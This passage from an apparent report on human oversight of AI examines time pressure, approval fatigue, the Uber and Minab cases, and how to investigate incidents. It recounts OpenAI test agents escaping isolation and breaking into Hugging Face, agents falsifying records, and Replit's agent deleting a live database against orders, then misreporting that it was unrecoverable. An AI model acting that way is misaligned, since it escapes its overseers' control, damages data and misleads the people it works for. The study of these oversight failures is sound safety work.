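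Rewards and feedback had a larger effect on trust than time pressure did. In the third experiment, some participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0%. The experiment did not separate the effect of the feedback from that of the bonus.

### Tasks that last minutes or hours

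In longer tasks, the timing of AI access starts to matter. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read conflicting documents and write an essay justifying a decision on a civic issue. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

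People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began without it when both had 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The extra time greatly improved the work of people who began without the chatbot, but helped the others little.

The experiment measured essay quality, not how many AI errors people caught, but it still suggests that giving reviewers more time will help little if they spend it with the AI's answer already in front of them. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of AI in emergency medical services, similarly concludes from earlier research that people rely on AI suggestions more when they have had little time to look at a case beforehand, and follow them less blindly when they have enough time afterwards. It also cites evidence that medical staff under high stress still carry out well-rehearsed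 checklists, while their communication and their memory of the case get worse. A check that staff have practised until it is routine may therefore work better on a busy night than general advice to be careful.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much work people hand over to AI in *Offloading Score*. They recorded 40 experienced developers who had either one or four hours to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. For each developer, they counted the steps taken (*n*) and estimated how many an average person would have needed without AI (*m*). The score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*, so someone who took 6 steps instead of 10 would score 0.4.

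Developers who had one hour had an average score of 0.451, compared with 0.308 for those who had four hours, a statistically significant difference. The one-hour group also kept a larger share of AI-written code, 15.2% compared with 5.2%, but with so few people this could be due to chance. Developers with higher scores generally understood their own programs less well, which could make later errors harder to find.

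The study is weaker evidence about time pressure than it appears, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed from earlier research that hurried people rely on AI more and used that assumption to test whether their score worked. If the two groups had scored the same, the natural conclusion would have been that the score was faulty.

### How many reviewers does a fast campaign need?

Outside the laboratory, an organisation can often choose how much time each case gets. In the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran in 2026, US forces struck about 1,000 targets. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person checking every target in turn would have 86 seconds for each. That does not mean that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds, because many people can work in parallel and planners may have examined some targets long before. The number of reviewers needed at any moment is:

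reviewers = targets × minutes per target / minutes available

For ten minutes each, this gives 1,000 × 10 / 1,440, or 6.9, which means seven people.

| Check on each target | Reviewers at any moment | People in three eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 21 |
| 10 minutes each by two people | 14 | 42 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 63 |

These are minimums, calculated as if nobody takes a break and targets arrive at an even rate. If each person reviews for six hours of an eight-hour shift, ten-minute checks need 28 people instead of 21. If half of the targets arrive in the first six hours, 14 reviewers have to work at once during that period to prevent a queue.

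Even so, these numbers are small for a military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day. Qualified people may be scarce, and a legal or intelligence review can take far longer than ten minutes. But a commander who says the pace left no time for checks should be able to explain why a few dozen more reviewers were not available.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said it killed well over 100 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The inquiry traced the mistake to outdated target data, which still showed the school as part of a neighbouring naval base.

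Nobody has established whether AI helped to select or check this target. The US military has said that it used AI tools in the campaign to sort through large amounts of data, and that people made the final decisions. Critics linked the strike to those tools because of the number of targets and the speed of the attacks. That is a reason to investigate, but AI could have been used in the campaign without playing any part in this strike, in which case the strike would not be an AI incident.

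The pace of the campaign is also only a possible factor. If the school had been on a target list with the wrong label for years, the military had years to correct it, and the rush of the first day explains less than it seems to. The rush would matter more if planners normally rechecked each target and skipped that step to keep up.

More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check something other than the old data, such as recent satellite images, which might have shown a school. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on the same database entry would probably have approved the strike with more confidence. To judge how much each factor contributed, an investigator would need to know when someone last verified the target, what the reviewers saw that day, whether any of it came from an AI system, and how long they looked at it.

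### One operator instead of two

The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how an organisation's decisions can weaken supervision when the supervisor is not busy. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted her path correctly. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second in such situations, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and relied on the operator to prevent a crash. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

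The operator was therefore the last safeguard, but she was looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. No one can reliably take over in a second, but she would have had several seconds if she had been watching the road.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to monitor the system and record events. It then removed the second person and left one operator to do both jobs. The cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and not doing enough to counter automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture.

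The operator's problem before the crash was boredom, which is closer to what Bainbridge described than to the time pressure in the countdown experiments. Uber saved labour by going from two operators to one, but proving that it was rushing would require internal records of why managers made the change and whether a launch date influenced them.

A second operator might not have prevented the crash by watching the road, since Skitka and colleagues found that adding a crew member did not reduce errors in their simulator. But a colleague's presence would probably have deterred the operator from watching a television show. Uber later resumed testing with two operators in each car and the Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

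### Amazon's outages

AI can itself create time pressure by producing work faster than people can check it. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers together to review a series of outages, and that an internal note listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the contributing factors.

Amazon disputed this account, saying that only one of the incidents under review involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

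Amazon sells AI coding tools and so has an interest in defending them, but its account is specific enough to check against its records. If the account is accurate, the engineer made a commission error, and the underlying problem was outdated information, as it apparently was in Minab. Neither version shows that the engineer was in a hurry. Amazon's records should show how long the engineer waited before applying the advice and whether he or she opened the wiki page, which might have had an old date on it.

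A common remedy is to have a senior engineer approve risky changes. Suppose four senior engineers each spend two hours a day on these reviews, or 480 minutes in total. With 40 changes a day, each change gets 12 minutes. If AI helps the team write 120 changes a day, each gets 4 minutes, even though nobody has shortened a deadline. Managers could limit the number of changes or hire more reviewers, but Rasmussen's account of drift suggests they will be tempted to keep the extra output.

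### What field data would settle the question

In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw says the next step is to study people in medicine, law and education. Workplaces already collect some of the data these studies would need. For each AI output, a hospital could record how many cases were waiting, how long the reviewer took, whether she opened the original images and what she decided.

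Comparing busy hours with quiet ones would not isolate the effect of time pressure, because the cases may also differ. An emergency department is busiest when it has the most seriously ill patients, and the AI may make more mistakes on them. Researchers could instead randomly assign teams to, say, 40 or 60 cases per shift, change the number each week, and plant the same kinds of errors at both workloads, as in the training trial proposed earlier.

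Suppose reviewers with 40 cases accept 90% of the AI's correct outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. If reviewers with 60 cases accept 96% of the correct outputs and 45% of the wrong ones, the heavier workload has made them more inclined to agree. If they accept 80% and 45%, they have become worse at telling right from wrong, and a reminder to be sceptical would not help them. If they accept 80% and 20%, they are relying on the AI less, perhaps because they no longer have time to read its advice.

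Researchers should also follow each team through whole shifts for several months. A one-hour experiment cannot show whether people check less at the end of a night shift, or whether they gradually start taking shortcuts.

Pressure to deploy quickly is harder to study, because a company rarely launches the same system both hastily and carefully. But a company with 20 sites could choose ten at random to start immediately and let the other ten start after three more months of testing and training. It could then compare how many errors got past the reviewers in each group's first months of use. Both groups should use the same version of the AI, because otherwise the company could mistake the effect of a better model for a benefit of waiting.

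## Can people supervise AI agents that act on their own?

Supervising an AI agent is harder than reviewing one recommendation at a time, because the agent takes actions itself. A pathologist who doubts an AI's estimate can disregard it, and nothing happens to the patient until she signs her report. But if a manager asks an agent to tidy the company's customer records, it may open files, write and run code, delete duplicates and email the sales team before anyone has looked at any step. People often miss an agent's mistakes unless something visibly goes wrong.

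### What changes when the system acts

Small risks add up over many steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a harmful mistake, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A supervisor who catches 90% of these mistakes cuts the chance that one gets through to about 10%, but only if she checks every step equally carefully.

Agents also leave more records than anyone can read. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At ten seconds each, one person would need 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them. The investigators also had about 1,300 very long records of what individual agents did and thought, and had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable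 AI agents". About 7% of the records they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents, so even someone who read all the records could not have taken them at face value.

Some actions take effect before anyone can review them. An editor can correct a bad draft, but nobody can unsend 10,000 emails.

Agents also let people supervise work that they could not do themselves, whereas a junior doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis has at least made diagnoses before. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, quote a programmer who "understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", accepted the agent's code and ran some tests.

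### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of approval fatigue, in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. The Therac-25 operators had developed a similar habit because the machine often stopped for minor reasons.

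Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. Like the very low override rates discussed earlier, this could mean either that users are inattentive or that most of the requests are sound.

In another analysis that year, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention. But the figures do not show whether they interrupted the right actions. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work that needs more correction.

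### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake and colleagues measured how well people catch an agent's mistakes. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed an automatic check and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, its code contained a defect but passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

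One task was to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far participants got with each defect:

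| Stage reached | Hidden defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects in different ways. Laziness explains few of the failures, since participants did some extra checking in 65 cases. Many of these checks were too general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognise it.

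A manager would have learned little from counting participants' clicks and keystrokes. When participants fixed a defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it, probably because they were reading and thinking. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes instead of 5.8, though they may have spent some of that time on the repair.

Knowledge of the work helped more than experience with agents. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result should concern companies that expect agents to let less skilled staff do skilled work.

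A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

Participants learned their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better. Practice may explain part of the gain. The gain also fits an earlier finding by Bahner and colleagues that experiencing a system's failures can change how people monitor it.

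The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. No participant wrote the code without an agent, so the experiment cannot show whether people find an agent's defects harder to spot than their own. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### Does supervising erode the ability to supervise?

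Mitchell and colleagues think the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Applying Bainbridge's argument to agents, they say that a supervisor who no longer does the task herself loses the skill and alertness she needs to check it. Their position paper draws on decades of research but contains no new data.

Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge's automated plants did not have, because developers can train AI on its users' reactions. A tired supervisor may approve any plan that reads well. If developers count her approval as a success, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, and later supervisors would be even less likely to stop and think.

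Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. People's attention does lapse, as when one user told Dissanayake's team about scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked in the background. Skill loss is less certain, since the Polish study of colonoscopies suggested it and the Norwegian one did not. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training problem as a potential one and don't show that it has made any agent harder to supervise.

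They also discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than research on how people use them. This is reasonable, but the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved within a single session once they saw their results. At work, a supervisor who misses a hidden defect may not hear about it for months, if ever, and so has much less chance to adapt.

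### Who could have stopped OpenAI's test?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment designed to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. (Mitchell and Ghosh both work there.) Nobody had told the agents to do this, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report by OpenAI give these dates:

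| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
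| 5 July | A second alert showed that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and added restrictions, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A third alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in the next day |

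The agents got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after on-call staff had let the test continue. It is unclear why the staff did so. Suspicious behaviour may have looked normal in a test that asked agents to hack. All three alerts also came at a weekend, when companies usually have fewer people on duty, but there is no direct evidence that this affected the decision.

It is also unclear who had the final say. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff "advised" that there was no need to stop, so someone else may have made the decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the decision as the staff's own. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were not clear enough.

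An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blamed the incident mainly on people. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a partisan summary of that article, claims that engineers recognised that the model was exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene. This is close to what happened on 27 June. Townhall also claims that they let the experiment continue to see what the model could do, but OpenAI's account does not support that. The agents broke into Hugging Face after the restart, using a different weakness, and OpenAI says it discovered its own role only on 20 July.

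Stopping the test on 27 June might only have delayed the break-in. Staff did interrupt the tests on 5 July, but they fixed the weaknesses they knew about and started again two days later. By then, different people at OpenAI had seen the message board in May and in June, but the leaders responsible for the response did not realise that agents were working together. Someone who had connected the three events would have had a much stronger case for a long pause.

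Pressure to release models may have contributed. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that, months earlier, two employees had told executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously.

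The employees had identified a real gap. OpenAI already had software that looked for signs of misconduct in its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert would have helped only if the team had stopped the test, and staff who received one on 27 June did not stop it. The emails do not prove that anyone on call that day was thinking about a release date, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

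METR's investigators could not settle these questions because OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their work. Most of what is publicly known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI.

### A deleted database

An agent can do serious damage in an ordinary project with only one person in charge. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the business community SaaStr, described on social media how he had built an app with Replit's coding agent. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

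Lemkin was paying attention and had given a clear order, but that was not enough because the agent could fail to follow the order and still had access to the database. A course on AI errors would have helped him only if it had taught him to keep the agent away from live data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate the databases that agents work on from those customers depend on.

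### Which safeguards depend least on attention?

Replit's remedy keeps the agent from reaching the live database, so the agent cannot delete it even if the supervisor is asleep, tired or persuaded by a bad plan. Companies can also make an agent's actions reversible. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days and holds outgoing emails for an hour, a supervisor can review the finished work and still undo it. Neither measure is perfect. OpenAI's agents found ways around their restrictions, and restoring a customer's file does not restore its privacy if a stranger has already read it.

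For actions that nobody can undo, a person may still have to approve each one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving her attention for decisions that need human judgment, and letting her review related changes together. The benefit depends on how well the company chooses what to show her. Suppose she catches a share *d* of harmful actions when she has to approve everything, and a larger share *D* of those she sees when she has to approve only a selection. If the selection contains a share *s* of all harmful actions, it is better when:

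*s* × *D* > *d*

In an invented example, a supervisor has 50 minutes a day to review 150 requests from an agent. She has 20 seconds for each and might catch 30% of the harmful ones. If the company shows her only the ten that a filter rates riskiest, she has five minutes for each and might catch 80% of the harmful ones among them. The filter then has to select only 37.5% of all the harmful requests for her to catch as many as she would by reviewing everything. Even a fairly poor filter can therefore work better than a rushed review of every request. An agent might learn which actions the filter ignores, so the company should also show her a few of the other requests at random.

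Companies can also test whether the supervisor is still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's work and giving a break, different work or more training to a supervisor who misses them. They also suggest watching for approvals that get faster while the work gets no simpler. They acknowledge that these checks are workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results against staff. If managers reward long reviews, staff can leave the window open. Planted errors are harder to game, and *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that companies need them, because supervisors who had missed a defect were usually confident that they hadn't.

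For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had this rule applied on 27 June and the alert counted as severe, staff would have had to pause the test, because its agents really were moving through the network. Staff who want to continue now have to justify it, which makes stopping easier for a junior employee working on a Saturday. But at the average rate during the Hugging Face incident, agents could still exchange about 280 messages in those 30 minutes. OpenAI's eventual aim is for severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

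The victim, Hugging Face, also changed its procedures after the break-in, which began on a Saturday. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) promises that a serious warning will reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### Do more capable agents need less review?

People who rely on agents every day might answer that step-by-step review is a temporary measure, because as agents make fewer mistakes, more of the supervisor's interruptions will delay correct work. Dissanayake and colleagues also reject constant checking because it would defeat the purpose of delegating.

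Changing how an agent works can also prevent more harm than watching it does. After the incident, OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software controls from its customers' version of ChatGPT, and the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. No experiment with human supervisors has found a comparable improvement, although OpenAI designed this test itself, after it knew what had gone wrong.

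The incident also shows the weakness of the argument, since a less capable model would probably have given up on the tests or failed to get out. Better agents may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones can be more serious and harder to notice. Suppose an agent makes 20 harmful mistakes in 1,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 40% of them, so 12 get through. If its successor makes ten but the supervisor catches only 10%, nine get through, which is only a quarter fewer even though the agent made half as many mistakes.

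A company could find out how much review its agents need by randomly assigning teams to different arrangements. Some supervisors would approve every action, some only those that are hard to reverse, and some would step in only when an automatic monitor raised an alert. Researchers would plant harmful actions, as in the training trial proposed earlier, and count how many got past each group and how much correct work each group delayed. Approving everything would waste time if it caught no more harmful actions than the other arrangements, and if it caught many more, the company would have to decide whether that was worth the delay. The company would need to repeat the comparison for each new model, since an arrangement that works with one may fail with the next.

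Testing the claim that supervising erodes skill would require a longer trial. Half of the supervisors could spend one day a week doing the work without an agent, while the other half supervised full time. After a year, both groups would look for the same hidden errors. If the full-time supervisors found as many as the other group, Mitchell and colleagues would have overstated the danger for that kind of work. If they found fewer, a company that wanted reliable supervision would have to keep paying people to do some of the work without agents.

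## How an investigator tests for each factor

An investigator has to explain one incident that cannot be repeated exactly, whereas a company can repeat a trial for each new model. She can often find out within days what the AI system did, but finding out why nobody stopped it takes longer. She has to preserve the evidence, reconstruct what each person could see, compare that day with normal work, test each factor, and work out how the factors combined before she recommends changes.

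Human Factors 101, a website by a former safety inspector, quotes a warning from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz against thinking of a probable cause and then looking for evidence that supports it. An investigator who decides on the first morning that a reviewer was careless will probably find a hasty approval or a skipped course, because most people's records contain something similar.

### Preserving the evidence

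Evidence about people is easy to lose. Young (2024) observes in *The Role of Human Factors in Transport Accident Investigation* that investigators know how to collect physical evidence and documents but have little guidance on what to collect about people, so they have to anticipate what they will need. If the accident happened in the early hours, they should ask about shifts and sleep. If someone may have misread something, they should record the conditions before these change. An AI supplier can change the model or the interface overnight, so an investigator should immediately ask for a copy of the version in use and for any automatic deletion of records to stop.

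Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers to keep everything that went into and came out of the model and its surrounding software, with timestamps, the exact version and its settings. An investigator may then be able to rerun the incident. Such records may not exist for long. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose no storage at all. (Whether the law lets an investigator demand the records is a separate matter.)

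The AI system's logs contain little information about the person reviewing it, so the investigator needs the screen the reviewer used, the times when messages arrived and when she opened them, the length of her queue, the staff rota and the training records.

She also needs to interview people soon after the incident. IOGP's *Demystifying Human Factors* (2018), a guide from an association of oil and gas producers, warns that leading questions, discussion with colleagues and even writing a statement can create false memories. If several witness statements are extremely similar, the team may have settled on a shared account. The guide advises interviewing people one at a time, asking first for everything they remember and saving specific questions for the end. The National Academies' *Airside Operations Safety* (2022) gives an airport example of a leading question, in which the interviewer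 asks whether rain and fog had made a sign very hard to see. Asking a reviewer whether she trusted the AI too much would be just as leading.

Young and IOGP disagree about how to deal with a witness's fear of blame. Young would stress at the start that nobody is looking for a culprit. IOGP advises against mentioning blame at all, because even a reassurance can make people worry about it. Neither cites a comparison of the two approaches.

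### Rebuilding what each person could see

After an incident, everyone knows which output was wrong. The reviewer saw it among dozens of others, and an investigator who forgets this will judge her with hindsight bias. One protection is a timeline that separates the facts from what reached the person. Here is an invented example, in which a pharmacist approves a dose that an AI system calculated from an outdated weight:

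| Time | What was true | What her screen showed | What she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | A nurse had corrected the patient's weight from 80 kg to 50 kg | 80 kg, with no date | Opened the case |
| 14:03 | The suggested dose was 60% too high | 800 mg, in the same type as every other dose | Approved it after nine seconds |
| 14:05 | The ward had sent a query about the weight | A small icon in another window | Opened the next case |

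The third column shows that nothing on her screen at 14:03 gave her reason to suspect the weight. A reader who looks only at the second column will wonder how she missed the problem.

The investigator can check her own judgment by giving the case to other pharmacists, mixed in with ordinary cases and with the outcome left out. To measure how much knowing the outcome biases judgment, she could tell half of a panel that the patient died and the other half that the patient recovered, then ask both how reasonable the approval was. Both halves judge the same decision, so any difference in their answers comes from the outcome they were told.

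IOGP recommends assuming that people's actions made sense to them at the time. This is a good starting point, but it can be wrong. The Louisiana lawyer, for example, had all the information he needed when he filed fabricated quotes, and a clerk had already warned him.

### Comparing the day with normal work

In February 2023 a signalling error in Greece put a passenger train and a freight train on the same track, and 57 people died. Young recalls that the prime minister blamed "tragic human error". Kletz thought that such explanations were about as useful as attributing falls to gravity. People will always make errors, so the investigator has to find out what made this one likely and why nothing caught it.

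IOGP illustrates this with an invented oil spill. An operator was draining water from a tank and was supposed to close the valve when oil appeared, but he wandered off. His supervisor blamed tiredness because the operator had a new baby. An investigator who accepted this plausible explanation would have missed other causes. The operator's colleagues said that everybody left the drain running because they had too much else to do, and that oil was hard to spot in the fast-flowing water anyway. Two years earlier, an engineer had proposed an automatic valve, but her proposal was stuck in a backlog that managers didn't know about, along with at least four other safety improvements. Tiredness may still have contributed, but a well-rested operator could have caused the same spill.

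The guide therefore recommends that investigators compare how people should have done the work, how they usually did it and how they did it that day. AI review systems often record the usual practice automatically. If the pharmacist's colleagues also spend about nine seconds on each dose, the investigator should ask why the whole team checks so quickly. If they normally spend a minute, she should ask what was different about this pharmacist or this afternoon.

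Common practice can still be unsafe, because the whole team may have drifted in the way Rasmussen described. The investigator should therefore also look for similar errors that somebody caught. If another pharmacist noticed an outdated weight the month before, the difference between the two cases may be the best clue.

### Tests that can rule a factor out

Almost every workplace has an imperfect course, a cluttered screen, a hierarchy and a deadline. An investigator who looks only for signs of each factor will usually find all four. She also has to decide what evidence would make her drop a factor:

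| Factor | Evidence to collect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Attendance, course content and performance on realistic errors | The reviewer had recently caught the same kind of error |
| Interface | The actual screen, device and sequence of messages | Nearly all comparable users notice the error in a replay |
| Authority | Signs of doubt, past overrides and what happened to the people who made them | The reviewer had no doubts, or staff often override the system without trouble |
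| Time pressure | Review times, queues, staffing and targets | The same kind of error gets through just as often when work is quiet |

**Training.** An attendance list doesn't show whether the course covered this kind of error or whether anyone remembered it. The US armed forces' guide to classifying accidents, in Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data*, warns that past exposure to information "does not imply 'knowledge' of it". The best evidence of competence dates from before the incident, because afterwards everyone knows what to look for. If trained and untrained colleagues miss the error equally often, the reviewer's absence from the course explains little, although a better course might still have helped. If the investigator does find a lack of competence, Human Factors 101 recommends asking why the employer's selection or training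 failed to prevent it.

**Interface.** In the replay described earlier, the investigator must have comparable users work through the whole sequence on the same kind of device, with ordinary cases mixed in. Participants shown only a screenshot of the crucial moment would know where to look.

**Authority.** The investigator first needs to establish whether the person doubted the output and, if she did, what she expected to happen if she spoke up. IOGP suggests asking the employee how she understood an instruction, the manager what he meant by it, and other managers what they normally expect. For example, a manager who says "we want everyone to use the tool" may mean only that staff should open it, while staff hear that they should not disagree with it. Even if nobody has been disciplined for overriding the tool, staff may have been too afraid to try. Managers should not interview their own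 staff, who may be afraid to speak openly to them.

To test for time pressure, the investigator should compare the time the reviewer spent on the case with her usual time and with the time a proper check takes. If she spent longer than usual, haste is a less likely explanation, unless she left the window open while doing something else. Fatigue can look like haste, so the National Academies' checklist suggests tracing the previous 72 hours of each person involved.

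### A calculation of reliance

Override records look like direct evidence of overreliance, but they are easy to misread. Suppose an AI system handled 1,000 cases and got 50 wrong. Reviewers overrode 40 of its outputs, 15 of which were wrong:

| | AI wrong | AI right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Accepted | 35 | 925 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewers caught 15 of the 50 errors, or 30%, and overturned 25 of the 950 correct outputs, or 2.6%. Even if they corrected all 15 errors they caught, 60 errors remained, ten more than the AI made alone.

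Although 70% of the AI's errors got through, the table does not show whether the reviewers relied on the AI too much, because it does not show what they could have known. The 35 errors may have looked exactly like the 925 correct outputs. If so, a reviewer should accept any output from that group, because it has a 96% chance of being right.

The investigator therefore needs a comparison group of similar reviewers who judge the same cases without seeing the AI's answers. Here are two results she might get:

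| | With AI | Without AI, first possibility | Without AI, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the AI was wrong (of 50) | 15 | 16 | 40 |
| Right answers where the AI was right (of 950) | 925 | 855 | 855 |
| Total errors | 60 | 129 | 105 |

If people working alone get only 16 of the 50 right, those cases are hard, and the AI's answers made little difference. If they get 40 right, the AI's wrong answers probably misled the reviewers in about 25 cases. Even then, the reviewers made far fewer errors overall with the AI than without it, so telling them to trust it less in general would be bad advice.

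A second comparison group could see the AI's answers on a clearer screen or have more time. If this group caught 35 of the 50 errors and overturned no more correct answers, people could tell wrong answers from correct ones under better conditions. The investigator would then have good evidence that the original screen or the lack of time led reviewers to accept too many of the AI's answers.

Someone also has to establish the right answer in the cases that reviewers accepted. An investigator who checks only the 40 overrides will find 15 errors and miss the other 35. If she checks a random sample of 200 accepted outputs, she should expect to find about seven of those 35. The catch rate of 15 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%, so another team that caught 40% of its errors might be no better.

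### Would it have happened anyway?

Nobody can rerun the day without a particular condition, but an investigator can estimate how that condition affects people in the same position. Suppose that 18 of 20 comparable users miss a warning on the original screen, and 4 of another 20 miss it on a clearer one. If the clearer screen never hides a warning that someone would have noticed on the original, the share of misses that it would have prevented is:

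(0.90 − 0.20) / 0.90 = 78%

The screen therefore probably caused the person in the incident to miss the warning, though about two in nine people who missed it would have done so anyway. These are rough figures from small groups. People in a replay also have nothing at stake and may suspect there is something to find.

Investigators cannot answer some questions even with a replay, such as whether the KLM captain at Tenerife would have stopped if his first officer had objected a second time. They should say so and label each finding as established, probable or possible. Young points out that most evidence about human factors is not definitive, and IOGP accepts that an investigator may have to report what "probably" happened.

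Factors can also do more damage together than separately. Suppose that reviewers miss these shares of an AI system's errors:

| | Normal workload | Heavy workload |
|---|---|---|
| Clear screen | 10% | 15% |
| Cluttered screen | 15% | 60% |

If the incident happened with a cluttered screen and a heavy workload, either fixing the screen or reducing the workload alone would cut the miss rate by 45 percentage points, but doing both would cut it by only 50. The organisation could therefore get most of the benefit from whichever remedy is cheaper, and it makes no sense to assign half the blame to each factor. An investigator who tested the screen only under a light workload would find a difference of five points and might dismiss it. She should change one factor at a time while keeping the others as they were during the incident.

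### Classifying causes with HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's theory into a list that investigators can use. It has 19 categories on four levels, which an AI incident could involve like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | A pharmacist approves a wrong dose without opening the patient's record |
| Preconditions | The screen shows an outdated weight, and 40 cases are waiting |
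| Supervision | A team leader gives the night shift to someone who has never used the system |
| Organisational influences | The hospital sets a target for approvals per hour |

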